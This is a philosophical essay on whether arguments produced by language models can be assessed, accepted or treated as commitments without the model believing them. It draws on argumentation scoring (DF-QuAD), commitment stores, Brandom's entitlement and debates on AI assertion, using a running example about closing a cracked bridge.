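1. A model writes arguments for and against a claim. It can also write arguments for and against each of those.
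2. A model gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. The claim itself gets a starting score, which is either the model's own estimate or a neutral 0.5.
3. A fixed rule combines the numbers. If the claim's final score is above 0.5, the system answers "true", and otherwise "false".

Their main experiments use a rule called DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ of the supporting arguments into one number, and does the same for the strengths *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ of the attacking arguments:

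*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × … × (1 − *s*ₘ)

*A* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ)

A side with no arguments gets 0. If *b* is the claim's starting score, its final score is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) when *S* is larger than *A*, and

*b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) otherwise.

Suppose the claim is that the town should close the bridge, with a starting score of 0.5. One supporting argument, with a strength of 0.6, cites the cracks and the code. Another, with a strength of 0.5, is that a crew can repair an empty bridge faster. The only attacking argument, with a strength of 0.4, is that the detour would delay ambulances. Then *S* = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and *A* = 0.4, so the final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the ambulance argument's strength is 0.9 instead, the final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the answer changes from "true" to "false".

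The official can see which number changed the answer and dispute it. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which a system wrongly rejected a claim. A user noticed that the main argument against the claim was fallacious and lowered that argument's strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrected the answer. Freedman and colleagues also prove that under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's score, and strengthening one against it never raises the score. But a change may have no effect. If one attacking argument has a strength of 1, changing the others leaves *A* at 1. The researchers point out that a different rule satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

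DF-QuAD also cannot detect repetition. With one supporting argument at 0.6 and one attacking argument at 0.4, a claim that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.60. If the model repeats the supporting argument in different words, *S* rises to 0.84 and the claim's score to 0.72, although the official has learned nothing new.

### Where do the strengths come from?

The larger problem is that a model estimates the strengths. The prompt asks for one percentage that reflects both how well the argument supports or refutes the claim and how accurate the argument is, which Govier's criteria treat separately. The ambulance argument might get a strength of 0.4 because the model rated the twenty-five minutes as doubtful, or because it rated the figure as accurate but the delay as less important than the cracks. The official would need to check the figure with a map and a stopwatch, and weigh the delay against the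 cracks herself. The rule shows how the strengths produced the answer but not why the model chose them, so she still has to trust a model's judgment unless she replaces the numbers with her own.

The starting score can matter as much as the arguments. Freedman and colleagues use the example of a claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument has a strength of 0.85, the attacking argument has a strength of 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. Working backwards through DF-QuAD gives a starting score of about 0.71. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, it would have reached only 0.575.

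The accuracy results support the same conclusion. Freedman and colleagues tested seven fairly small models on three sets of 500 claims, one set each on common misconceptions, general reasoning and medicine. Half the claims in each set were true. They tested GPT-4o, a larger model, only on the medical claims. The first column of numbers below averages the results across the seven models and three sets. The argumentative systems shown are the simplest version, with one argument on each side.

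| Method | Seven smaller models, all claims | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 66% | 85% |
| Ask it to reason step by step first | 68% | 85% |
| Arguments, starting from the model's own estimate | 66% | 83% |
| Arguments, starting from 0.5 | 60% | 74% |

Setting out the arguments reduced accuracy only slightly when the model also estimated the claim's starting score. Without that estimate, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by nine percentage points. Much of the system's success therefore seems to come from the model's own starting score, which the arguments then adjust. These models date from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model might write better arguments and estimate their strengths more accurately, but its estimates would still need checking.

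### Keeping a record of the reasoning

Software can also help by recording what someone needs to check. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI systems that carry out tasks. It has separate fields for what the system claimed, the kind of reasoning the claim needs, the evidence, the tests and their failures, what is missing, and the verdict. A system that follows the scheme must have such a record before it stores a memory or approves a plan. In the paper's example, a program planning a flood rescue predicts with confidence that a route will work, but its own measures of reliability contradict the prediction. Based on the record, the system puts the plan on hold and requests a drone observation, then approves a different route.

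Chang and Chang present this example as an illustration and leave a full test to future work. They also state that TRACE's scores measure compliance with its own policy, and that no single objective measure of reasoning quality exists. They argue for the scheme partly by claiming that reasoning is not in the language model at all. But they concede that researchers have found signs of planning inside models, so the defensible claim is only that whatever happens there isn't available in a form others can check, which is still reason enough to want a record.

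In the bridge example, the field for missing evidence could list whether anyone has repaired the girders since the inspection, which the model's original text never mentioned. An empty field is easier to notice than a premise missing from fluent prose. But if a model enters "no repairs since the inspection" in the record, the official still has to call the maintenance crew to confirm this.

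## Does an argument need an author who believes it?

The official would have to call the maintenance crew even if a person had written the case for closing the bridge. People often write arguments they don't believe. A defence lawyer may argue for the innocence of a client she thinks is guilty. For centuries the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against declaring a candidate a saint, whatever he thought of the candidate. In both cases the audience knows the speaker's role, so the argument doesn't mislead them about the speaker's view.

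Mathematicians also reason from claims they reject. To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, *N*. But *N* + 1 is a larger whole number, which contradicts the supposition. She neither believes the supposition nor offers it as true. She claims only that it leads to a contradiction, and she presumably believes that. The proof shows that an argument can use a claim its author doesn't believe, but it doesn't show that an author can offer premises as true without believing them.

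A committee report can make an argument that no member fully believes. Suppose three engineers write a joint report on a bridge and vote separately on whether the cracks are long, whether they are in the main girders, and whether the safety code's closure rule covers a bridge of this age. Each engineer doubts a different one of these claims, so each claim passes by two votes to one. The report states all three and concludes that the code requires closure. The premises support the conclusion even though no engineer believes all of them, and a reader can check each one against the bridge and the code.

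It therefore seems that an argument can be good even if nobody who wrote it believes it. Its author might still be wrong to present it. Since 2019, philosophers have debated this in connection with their own journals.

### May an author publish what she doesn't believe?

In *Publishing without belief*, Plakias (2019) argues that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work that one does not believe. She writes in the abstract that, if she is right, it shouldn't matter whether she believes her own arguments. In one of her examples, an author has found a good reply to an objection to nonnaturalism, roughly the view that moral facts are not part of the natural world. He rejects nonnaturalism for other reasons, but he calls his article "A Defence of Nonnaturalism" and doesn't mention those reasons.

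Journals usually hide an author's name from referees so that the referees judge the evidence in the paper. Plakias, in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, imagines recommending a paper and then discovering that its author has just published an argument for the opposite view. She would be surprised, but she thinks she should not change her verdict. She also thinks that requiring authors to believe what they publish would be unfair to cautious ones. Some philosophers lose confidence in a view when able colleagues reject it, and under such a rule they would publish less than colleagues who ignore disagreement.

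Plakias originally defended even an author who hoaxes a journal. She now accepts that the hoaxer does wrong, because he presents a parody as research, and she finds it plausible that authors should not publish what they know to be false. Her position is therefore strongest for authors who have doubts or no settled view.

The nonnaturalism article's author has reasons for rejecting the view, but he doesn't share them with his readers. Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don’t Believe*, thinks this is the real problem. He describes a philosopher who opposes interrogation by torture but thinks one popular objection to it fails. She refutes that objection in an article called "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture" and leaves out the better objections, partly because they would make the article harder to publish. The article makes a generation of philosophers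 more sympathetic to torture.

The author's refutation may be faultless, but Sarıhan objects to the article as a whole, whose merit also depends on what she withheld. He doesn't object every time an author makes a claim she doesn't believe. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly plants a strong, inexplicable doubt in an author's brain the night before her article appears. She searches her argument for a flaw and finds none. Sarıhan thinks she may let the article appear, because she is withholding no evidence from her readers. But if an author's doubts rest on reasons that bear on the claim, she should disclose those reasons, and a sentence such as "this argument is sound assuming that ..." may be enough.

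Sarıhan says in a footnote that he is not fully confident in his own thesis, for reasons he will not reveal. He adds that readers who think he should have revealed them ought to agree that withholding such reasons makes a publication worse.

Plakias replies that articles with cautious claims attract less attention. She also argues that some authors doubt themselves rather than their evidence, and so cannot trust their own judgement about how far to qualify a claim. Her example is Rayna, an insecure graduate student who publishes a chapter of her dissertation. When critics attack it, Rayna loses what confidence she had, but she goes on defending her argument, which is in fact correct, because her job depends on it.

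Rayna's case is a good objection to a rule that authors must believe what they publish, but it is much less effective against Sarıhan. At first Rayna has no specific reason for her doubt, so she has nothing to disclose. By the time she has specific reasons, her critics have already published them.

### Claims that readers take on trust

In 2020 Will Fleisher proposed a compromise based on a claim's purpose. An author may publish a claim she does not believe if it is meant to start a productive debate, because readers will argue with it rather than take her word for it. But readers will rely on her if the claim is meant to add to the shared body of evidence, so she must then believe it with good reason. Fleisher's example of the second case is Nelson, who writes an encyclopedia article about a debate in ethics after reading only a small part of the work he describes, and who believes few of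 the claims he makes.

Plakias agrees that Nelson did something wrong, but she thinks his mistake was failing to read the papers. This seems right, because if Nelson had carelessly convinced himself that his summaries were accurate, he would have satisfied a rule that required only belief, and his readers would have been no better off. Fleisher answers that if Nelson had done the reading, he would have had enough evidence to believe his claims and ought to have believed them. Plakias replies that not believing them would be irrational but would not breach any special duty of authors.

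The same claim can also have both roles. A student may learn from an encyclopedia that a certain philosopher was a moral realist, while a specialist may dispute that claim. Sarıhan adds that even an article meant to start a debate offers evidence, since its arguments are supposed to make some view more credible. Fleisher's distinction is therefore hard to apply to whole articles, but it does identify a difference between readers. The official can compare (P1) with the inspection report, while a resident without access to the report has to take (P1) on trust.

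### The case for requiring belief

Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, defends the requirement that Plakias rejects. His rule covers an article's main thesis, its central evidence, its account of how the researchers gathered that evidence, and its descriptions of other people's views. It doesn't cover suppositions made to refute them, and it allows exceptions.

Buckwalter first argues that belief is connected to truth. People cannot believe things at will, and their beliefs generally respond to evidence, so other things being equal, a claim is slightly more likely to be true if its author believes it. Plakias answers that the author's belief only stands in for the author's evidence, which the article should give directly. She also points out that writing the article can produce the belief. Melnikoff and Strohminger found evidence in 2020 that people who have to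 defend a position become more convinced of it, an effect called advocacy bias.

Buckwalter also argues that a belief requirement makes authors more careful about what they claim. A researcher who doesn't believe that we live in a computer simulation may still believe that the evidence for it is strong, and she can publish that instead. In the nonnaturalism article, the author could claim only to have answered one objection. This seems a clear improvement, because answering an objection to a view doesn't show that the view is true. But claiming more than that would be a fault even if the author believed it, and a referee could find the overstatement by comparing the conclusion with the premises.

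Buckwalter's best argument is that readers rely on authors' sincerity for what referees cannot check. Much of what scientists do in a study never appears in the published article, so readers have to assume that the scientists did what they say and left out nothing important. This assumption is reasonable because readers expect sincerity, and they would soon stop expecting it from a journal that tolerated hoaxes. Plakias could reply that readers need scientists to be honest about their research, and that scientists can do this while doubting their conclusions. A chemist can report all her measurements accurately while suspecting that her explanation of them is wrong. This reply works for the conclusion, but the chemist still has to believe her report of what she did, because otherwise she is misleading her readers.

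Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright argue that scientists need not believe the conclusions they put forward. In their view, science progresses through the work of many people, and it benefits when some of them advance hypotheses that the current evidence does not favour, so that others can test them. They discuss the physicist William Henry Bragg, who from 1907 argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist of material particles. In 1908 he wrote that this was "almost surely" true of X-rays. He later called the theory "the best model to be devised at present" in a private letter and said he had "no right to claim more". In 1912 an experiment with crystals showed that X-rays behave like waves, and Bragg's theory failed, but his papers had encouraged a great deal of useful research.

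Buckwalter replies that Bragg often hedged in public, and that his remark about having no right to claim more suggests he recognised a duty to match his claims to his beliefs. The dates also weaken the example, because a letter Bragg wrote in 1910 is poor evidence that he didn't believe what he published in 1908. But Dang and Bright's general argument doesn't depend on Bragg, and it is plausible for specialists who know that a new paper may well be wrong. Dang and Bright don't extend it to what scientists tell policy-makers, and a town official deciding about a bridge is much more like a policy-maker than a rival physicist.

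### An argument's merit and its author's duties

Much of this dispute disappears once we ask separately whether an argument is good and whether its author has behaved well. Sarıhan says that lack of belief is not the problem, and Plakias agrees that authors must be diligent and must not misrepresent their work. The torture article contains a good argument against one objection, but its author has treated her readers badly. In a carelessly written article, an honest author may believe a worthless argument.

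The two questions are still connected, because an author's reasons for doubt may also be reasons to think her argument insufficient. If she hasn't answered a strong objection, her case is weaker than it looks, whether or not she knows of the objection. Her doubt matters to readers mainly because it could have led them to the objection.

Suppose the deputy emails a resident the model's argument for keeping the bridge open, which doesn't mention the cracks. The deputy knows about the cracks and the resident doesn't, so the deputy should tell the resident about them, whether or not the model believes what it wrote. The official can also ask the model for the strongest objections to its own argument. A model can list objections without having doubts, so she doesn't need to find out whether it doubts the argument. She can't assume the list is complete, but an honest human author may also miss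 an objection.

### Reports that no single person believes

Group reports are awkward for anyone who thinks an argument needs an author who believes it, because scientific papers sometimes have thousands of authors. Buckwalter calls a paper an *incredulous collaboration* if at least one of its authors does not believe its core claims. He expects such papers to be fairly rare, since colleagues who disagree can weaken a claim until everyone believes it. The three engineers, for example, could have written that the code "probably" requires closure. Psychologists sometimes do this deliberately in *adversarial collaborations*, in which opponents design a study together and publish only what they can all accept.

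That solution works less well when a report must make a definite recommendation. Buckwalter therefore considers whether the group itself could believe a claim that some of its members do not. Margaret Gilbert holds that groups can have beliefs of their own, while K. Brad Wray holds that groups accept claims rather than believe them. If either is right, the engineers' committee could have an attitude to the whole report that none of the engineers has individually. Buckwalter's last resort is to weaken the belief requirement as the number of authors grows. But he then asks what attitude authors should have towards their conclusion, if not belief.

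Wray's answer fits the engineers more naturally. They agreed on a procedure for choosing premises, voted, and used the results to reach a recommendation. We can describe this without deciding whether a committee has a mind.

The engineers' report shows that people can use a report that no one person fully believes. This precedent only partly applies to models, because two people who had looked at the evidence supported each premise in the engineers' report, while a model's text may contain a premise that nobody has considered. A committee also has members who can answer for its report, which raises the question of commitment.

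### What is acceptance?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known account of acceptance in a 1992 book. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, quotes Cohen's definition of acceptance as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" something, for use as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a given context. Cohen connects belief with feeling that something is true. Engel finds this notion of feeling obscure, but he thinks the contrast between belief and acceptance is useful without it.

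People can choose what to accept, but they normally can't directly control what they believe. Engel points out that he could not believe at will that his trousers were on fire, even for a large sum of money. But the defence lawyer can decide to reason from the premise that her client is innocent.

Acceptance also depends on context. Engel takes an example from Michael Bratman about a woman who plans to build a house and gets several cost estimates. The highest is £20,000. She doesn't believe the house will cost that much, but she accepts the figure when deciding whether she can afford to start. If someone offered a prize for the closest guess at the final cost, she would give a lower number. Her beliefs are the same in both situations, but she reasons from different premises.

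She accepts the high figure because running out of money halfway would be much worse than having some left over. This practical reason doesn't make the figure more likely to be correct. Kant described a doctor who has to treat a dangerous illness he cannot identify with certainty. The doctor settles on consumption as his best diagnosis and acts on it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, mentions scientists who use Newtonian mechanics where it is a good approximation, although they do not believe it is strictly true. An engineer calculating the load on a bridge does the same.

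Beliefs come in degrees, but in any one piece of reasoning a person either uses a premise or doesn't. The official may be 90% sure that the inspection was right, but when she plans for tonight she has to decide whether to rely on it. Cohen also holds that people who accept some premises thereby accept whatever they can see follows from them. Someone who accepts (P1) and (P2) must also accept that the code requires closure, unless she gives up a premise or fails to see the connection.

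Other philosophers use "acceptance" differently. For Bas van Fraassen, a scientist who accepts a theory must believe that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning right about everything observable, but need not believe what it says about unobservable things such as electrons. Robert Stalnaker's notion is wider than Cohen's. For him, to accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some purpose, so believing, presupposing and supposing are all ways of accepting. A reader who supposes (P1) and (P2) just to see whether (C) follows accepts them in Stalnaker's sense, but arguably not yet in Cohen's, because she has not adopted them as premises for deciding anything.

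Engel doubts that acceptance is as independent of belief as Cohen claims. Someone who accepts that it will rain, and so takes an umbrella, normally thinks rain is fairly likely. The builder would not plan around £20,000 without some belief about how likely the cost is to reach it. Engel even argues that a lawyer accepts his client's innocence because he believes the client is guilty, since otherwise he would not need to adopt a policy. That seems wrong, because a lawyer with no opinion about the client's guilt would adopt the same policy. But the lawyer does need other beliefs, for example about what his job requires. If Engel is right that acceptance depends on other beliefs, something can accept an argument's premises without believing them, but it must still have some beliefs.

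### Who accepts the premises of a model's argument?

The reader can accept a premise without being sure it is true. Suppose it is evening, the official has the inspection report, and the maintenance crew is not answering the phone. She doesn't know whether anyone has repaired the girders, so she cannot be sure of (P3). She decides to assume that nobody has, and puts barriers across the bridge until morning, because a needless closure for one night would do far less harm than a collapse. She might refuse to rely on the same premise to order new girders, because they would be expensive and the order could wait until the crew answers. Her policy is voluntary, has a practical reason, and applies to one decision, so it meets Cohen's conditions.

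Accepting (P3) doesn't make it *acceptable* in Govier's sense. The official has a good reason to act as if nobody has repaired the girders, but the harm a collapse would cause isn't evidence about what the crew did last week. The argument for closure is therefore no stronger, though she has a sensible way to act before she can finish assessing it.

It is less clear whether the model accepts anything. Suppose the official asks it for a closure plan. It routes traffic through the next village, tells the ambulance service about the delay, and advises against letting even light vans across because the cracks are in the main girders. If she then says the cracks are actually in the handrail, it withdraws the advice about vans. The claim about the girders evidently affected the later steps.

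But making a difference to later steps isn't enough for acceptance. The Lean proof of the bridge argument also depended on (P1), but nobody would say that Lean has adopted a policy of treating the bridge as cracked. Cohen's definition requires a policy, which one can adopt for a purpose and set aside when the purpose changes.

Bratman's house example suggests a test for this. The official could give a model several estimates for repairing the bridge, ask for a cautious budget, and then ask for its best guess at the final cost. If the model uses the highest estimate for the budget and a lower figure for the guess, its use of premises depends on context and purpose, as the builder's does. A current model would probably pass, since users often ask for cautious plans. A harder test would be whether the model keeps the premise for as long as the purpose lasts. Slocum and colleagues found that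 models often abandoned claims stated in their prompts after a few objections. People may also withdraw what they have accepted, but someone who drops a premise whenever a questioner objects hardly has a policy of relying on it.

The hardest condition to meet is that acceptance must be voluntary. When the deputy tells a model to argue for keeping the bridge open, the deputy has chosen the conclusion and has the practical reason for defending it. A lawyer also takes instructions, but she can weigh them against her other aims and decline the case. Models, too, sometimes refuse requests, and they sometimes add assumptions nobody asked for, such as that repairs will take a month. Models meet the condition if "voluntary" means only that instructions and purposes can change which premises a system uses. We don't know whether they meet it if "voluntary" means that the system must have its own aims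 and choose premises to serve them.

Cohen's account supports the more demanding reading. He classes acceptance with intention, as something people do at will, and belief with desire, as something that happens to them. His definition of acceptance doesn't mention machines, but it can be applied to them. A machine that could not feel anything to be true would have no beliefs in his sense, though this alone would not prevent it from accepting premises. A machine without intentions, however, probably could not accept them. So anyone who says that a model accepts its premises, to avoid saying that it believes them, has to defend a claim about the model's intentions and perhaps, if Engel is right, about some of its beliefs too.

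The official can use the argument without settling that dispute. She put out the barriers because she accepted (P3), and if the crew calls in the morning to say they welded the girders last week, she is the one who has to give up (P3).

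## Can a model be committed to a claim without believing it?

The official accepted (P3) as a private policy for one night, but commitments are public. If the model's answer to her is that nobody has repaired the girders, and its later answer is that a crew has welded them, she can point out the contradiction, whatever was going on inside the program. The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin worked out a way to keep track of commitments in his 1970 book *Fallacies*.

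### Keeping a record

Hamblin treated a discussion as a game with rules. Each participant has a *commitment store*, a list of the claims that the participant has stated or conceded and has not withdrawn. In simplified form, the main rules are:

- Stating a claim adds it to the speaker's store. It also enters the hearer's store unless the hearer denies it, declines to commit to it or asks for a reason.
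- Someone who is asked "Why?" must withdraw the claim, deny it or give reasons, and the reasons enter the store as well.
- Saying "no commitment" to a claim removes it from the speaker's store.

Suppose the official has the inspection report and the code in front of her when she questions the model. Write (W) for the claim that a crew welded the girders last week. The stores might change like this:

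| What happens | Model's store | Official's store |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends closing the bridge, and the official asks why. | (C) | empty |
| The model gives (P1), (P2) and (P3) as reasons. The official grants the first two, which she has checked, and declines (P3). | (C), (P1), (P2), (P3) | (P1), (P2) |
| The official states (W), and the model doesn't dispute it. | (C), (P1), (P2), (P3), (W) | (P1), (P2), (W) |
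| The model withdraws (P3). | (C), (P1), (P2), (W) | (P1), (P2), (W) |

When the official mentions the welding, the model's store becomes inconsistent, because (P3) includes the claim that nobody has repaired the girders. Withdrawing (P3) removes the inconsistency, but the rules leave (C) in the store without one of its premises. The official has to ask "Why?" again, and the model then has to give another reason or withdraw the recommendation.

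A clerk could keep this record without any opinion about what either party thinks. Hamblin intended this, and said that people's statements commit them whether or not they believe what they say. The commitment-stability marks in the study by Henselmans and colleagues are a rough version of the same record.

Questions can create commitments too. Under Hamblin's rules, someone who asks whether the crew welded the girders on Monday or Tuesday is committed to the claim that they did it on one of those days. The hearer is also committed to this unless she objects. A model that answers "Tuesday" has therefore conceded that the crew welded the girders, although nobody stated it.

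### How freely can a speaker back out?

Hamblin's rules let either party withdraw almost anything at any time. A model could therefore get through any questioning by dropping each claim the official challenged and restating it a little later. But a ban on withdrawals would be worse, because a model that had just learned about the welding would have to keep defending (P3).

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe address this problem in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) by letting the rules depend on the kind of discussion. In a rigorous discussion, a party cannot withdraw its concessions. A more permissive discussion lets a party withdraw a claim, but if its remaining commitments still imply that claim, it must give up at least one of them as well. For example, a model cannot withdraw the claim that the code requires closure while keeping both (P1) and (P2).

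Walton and Krabbe also separate assertions from concessions. A speaker has to defend an assertion if asked, but a concession only allows the other side to use a claim. When the model let the remark about welding pass, it conceded (W), so the official can argue from (W) but can't ask the model to prove it.

They add *dark-side commitments*, which a participant holds without having stated them and which a good discussion brings to light. The idea is realistic for people, who often discover what they think by arguing. It is much less useful for models, because working out a model's unstated convictions would require deciding what it believes. An assessor can avoid this by considering only what the model has said and what follows from it.

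All these rules assume that the same party is present throughout, which isn't obvious for a model. The deputy and the official used the same model in separate conversations. A single store for the model may contain both (C) and the opposite recommendation, while separate stores for each conversation can each be consistent. Separate stores are better for assessing an argument, since the official wants to know whether *this* case for closure is coherent. But they don't help if she wants somebody who will still stand by the advice next month.

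### Commitment and entitlement

A commitment store doesn't show whether a party had the right to make its claims. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom distinguishes commitment from *entitlement*. A speaker who asserts something is committed to it and to what follows from it, but she is entitled to it only if she has adequate reasons or can properly rely on someone else who has. Often she is entitled by default, without having to justify her claim first, and she stays entitled until someone raises a reasonable challenge that she cannot meet.

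Suppose the model wrote (P1) without having received the inspection report. It is committed to (P1) but not entitled to it, even if the girders are cracked. The official has read the report, so she is entitled to (P1) independently of the model. She can consistently say that the model should not have stated (P1) and that (P1) is a good premise.

For Brandom, each participant also keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements from their own point of view. If the clerk put the wrong bridge's name on the report, an engineer who knows this will regard the official as committed to (P1) but not entitled to it, while the official regards herself as both. On this view, there is no neutral score to settle the disagreement, so they have to compare evidence.

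Entitlement can also pass from one person to another. If a resident repeats (P1) and a neighbour challenges him, he can refer the neighbour to the council, which has the report, or to the model, if he heard the claim there. The model will produce reasons on request, but whether this meets the challenge depends on the reasons. If the model has no access to the report, a second paragraph from it adds nothing to the first.

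In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, a student journal article, Muhammad (2026) applied Brandom's standard to a short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested them, first by moving the discussion into more moral language and then by stipulating an empirical finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing any claim. One answer can't establish how models behave in general, but a commitment store would expose a vague retreat like this one, because the assessor has to decide whether to cross the claim out.

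### A precedent from software agents

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted programs from different companies to exchange information and make deals. They needed a standard meaning for each type of message, and the leading proposals defined those meanings in terms of mental states. Under the standard from FIPA, an industry body, a program could properly send an "inform" message only if it believed the content and intended the receiving program to believe it too.

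In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody could verify from outside whether a program followed such a standard. A buyer cannot inspect the seller's software, and even someone with the code might be unable to tell which parts were beliefs. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. In each commitment, a debtor owes something to a creditor.

Suppose a steel supplier's program tells a town's purchasing program that new girders will arrive on Friday. The mental definition would require the town to find out whether the supplier's program believed this. Under Singh's approach, the message creates a commitment to the town, and anyone with the message log and the delivery records can check whether the supplier kept it.

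Singh's argument was about verification, so it holds whether or not programs have minds. That makes it a good precedent for assessing the model's argument by its public record. It is a weaker precedent for holding a model responsible, because the program's commitment matters in practice when a company will answer for it. If the girders arrive late, the town can complain to the supplier.

### Do the model's words mean anything?

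A commitment store records claims, but some philosophers deny that a model's text contains any. In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only when they are produced with certain intentions, and that models lack those intentions. They still accept that models produce fluent and informative text.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) sets out this argument and two others for the same conclusion. A case from *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) shows the argument from intentions most clearly. If ants happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would not be saying anything about Chad, because they would not be trying to say anything.

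Another argument is that a model's words may not refer to anything. On *externalist* theories, a word refers to something in the world through a chain of uses that leads back to it. One version requires each speaker to repeat the word intentionally, which a model may be unable to do. The third argument is that a model isn't following the conventions of English if it can only do what its program makes it do. Driving on the left is a convention partly because people could drive on the right instead. A heart has no such alternative, so it doesn't pump blood by convention.

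The argument from convention seems the weakest. A model that writes "girder" could have written "beam", and would have if its training text had used that word. If "could have done otherwise" requires more than this, such as freedom from prior causes, people may not meet the condition either.

Externalism can also support the opposite conclusion. Cappelen and Dever explain the meaning of Lucie's credit score by the history of the system that produced it. Programmers trained the system on millions of old cases and corrected it until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. With different training data, the same initial program might have learned to predict people's politics. On their account, this history makes the score about creditworthiness, and the system needs no intentions of its own. They think existing externalist theories are tied too closely to features that only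 humans have. A similar account might connect a language model's use of "crack" to the people who saw cracks and wrote about them. Mallory admits that externalists seldom explain why training on human text would not be enough.

Some also doubt that text can teach a model what words mean. Schlangen (2025), in a keynote lecture on conversations with chatbots, cites Bender and Koller's claim that nobody can learn meaning from linguistic form alone. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person can partly grasp "red", and concepts such as addition or gene depend more on reasoning than on the senses. Many leading systems now also process images and sound.

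These disagreements may last a long time. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about what models can do to deep disagreements about language and thought. The official can judge the argument before these disagreements are settled. Mallory borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which natural cracks in a rock happen to spell the beginning of a story about three bears. People could read and enjoy the story although nobody wrote it. If the cracks spelled a proof that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician could check every step.

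Strictly speaking, the mathematician would be checking an argument she got by reading the marks as English. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the official can read the model's text the same way and adopt (P1) as her own premise. Doing so is harder when the meaning depends on who is speaking, as with "we" in the GPT-3 article.

### Playing along with a chatbot

If a model's words mean nothing, it is strange that people talk to chatbots so easily. One explanation is that these people are deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, came close to this view after his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program, even though she had watched him write it for months.

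Mallory thinks the secretary was probably playing a game of make-believe. In such games, an object can be a *prop* that determines what the players should imagine. A banana can be a dagger in a play, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Similarly, a chatbot's text can be a statement in the game even if it is meaningless outside the game.

Make-believe can still provide real information. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks us to imagine Italy as a boot, and we learn where Crotone is. Mallory argues that we can likewise learn from a chatbot by imagining that it is telling us something.

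This account fits a commitment store well. The official can record what the imaginary speaker has said, just as a reader can notice that a detective in a novel has contradicted himself. Williams and Bayne object that the account makes chatbots too much like calculators. Mallory sees no deep difference between the two in their ability to perform speech acts, though he thinks chatbots are better props. Williams and Bayne think a chatbot is closer to a human speaker, and the experiments on models' internal representations give their view some support.

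Many users also don't seem to be pretending. A commuter who asks a chatbot whether the bridge is open wants to know about the bridge. Mallory can answer that people may pretend without noticing, as they do with maps, but then it is hard to see what would count as evidence that someone wasn't pretending.

### Can a model assert anything?

A speaker can say a meaningful sentence without asserting it, as when someone says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. Williams and Bayne find weighty reasons both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions.

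There are some reasons to think a chatbot can be committed to a claim. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Chatbots also seem to use language in different ways, since we complain when one invents a fact in answer to a question but not when it invents one in a short story. They can also defend, explain and retract a claim, though imperfectly.

However, a model may be unable to assert anything, because assertion may require understanding, beliefs and intentions, and an ability to reason about what the hearer thinks. Few philosophers still hold that a speaker must believe what she asserts, since liars assert things too. But a liar has beliefs she could have stated instead, and if a model has no beliefs, it can be neither sincere nor insincere.

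Butlin and Viebahn (2025) raise a more social objection in *AI assertion*. They require that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model further trained to give correct answers may meet the first, but in their view it still fails the second.

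As Williams and Bayne report the view, hearers can sanction a speaker only if they track the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback makes some models sensitive to people's judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, which would probably require them to be conscious or to care about something. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism without being sanctioned.

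This explains why the thermometer doesn't seem to assert anything, but the requirement may be too strict. The author of an untraceable anonymous pamphlet asserts many things, although no reader can penalize him for a false one. Butlin and Viebahn could say that he is still the kind of being that can suffer from losing credibility. That seems right, but then the requirement is about what the speaker is like, and it is less clear why a claim needs such a speaker before anyone can challenge it.

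Williams and Bayne take an intermediate position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today has done something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may not fully understand the word, know the norms of assertion or worry about her credibility. Williams and Bayne call her a *proto-asserter*, and they say the same of chatbots, which have some of the relevant abilities in partial form. For example, researchers have made models treat false statements as true by changing the models' activations, and have found internal states that can start or interrupt a task such as translation. These states play part of the role of beliefs and intentions.

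Williams and Bayne argue that the recalibrating thermometer isn't a proto-asserter, even though it responds to complaints, because it can't explain or defend its readings or switch between different uses of language. Their argument is convincing, but it leaves open which obligations a proto-asserter has. We don't expect a toddler to justify answering "zoo!", and we ask her parents if the answer matters.

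### Respect for the listener

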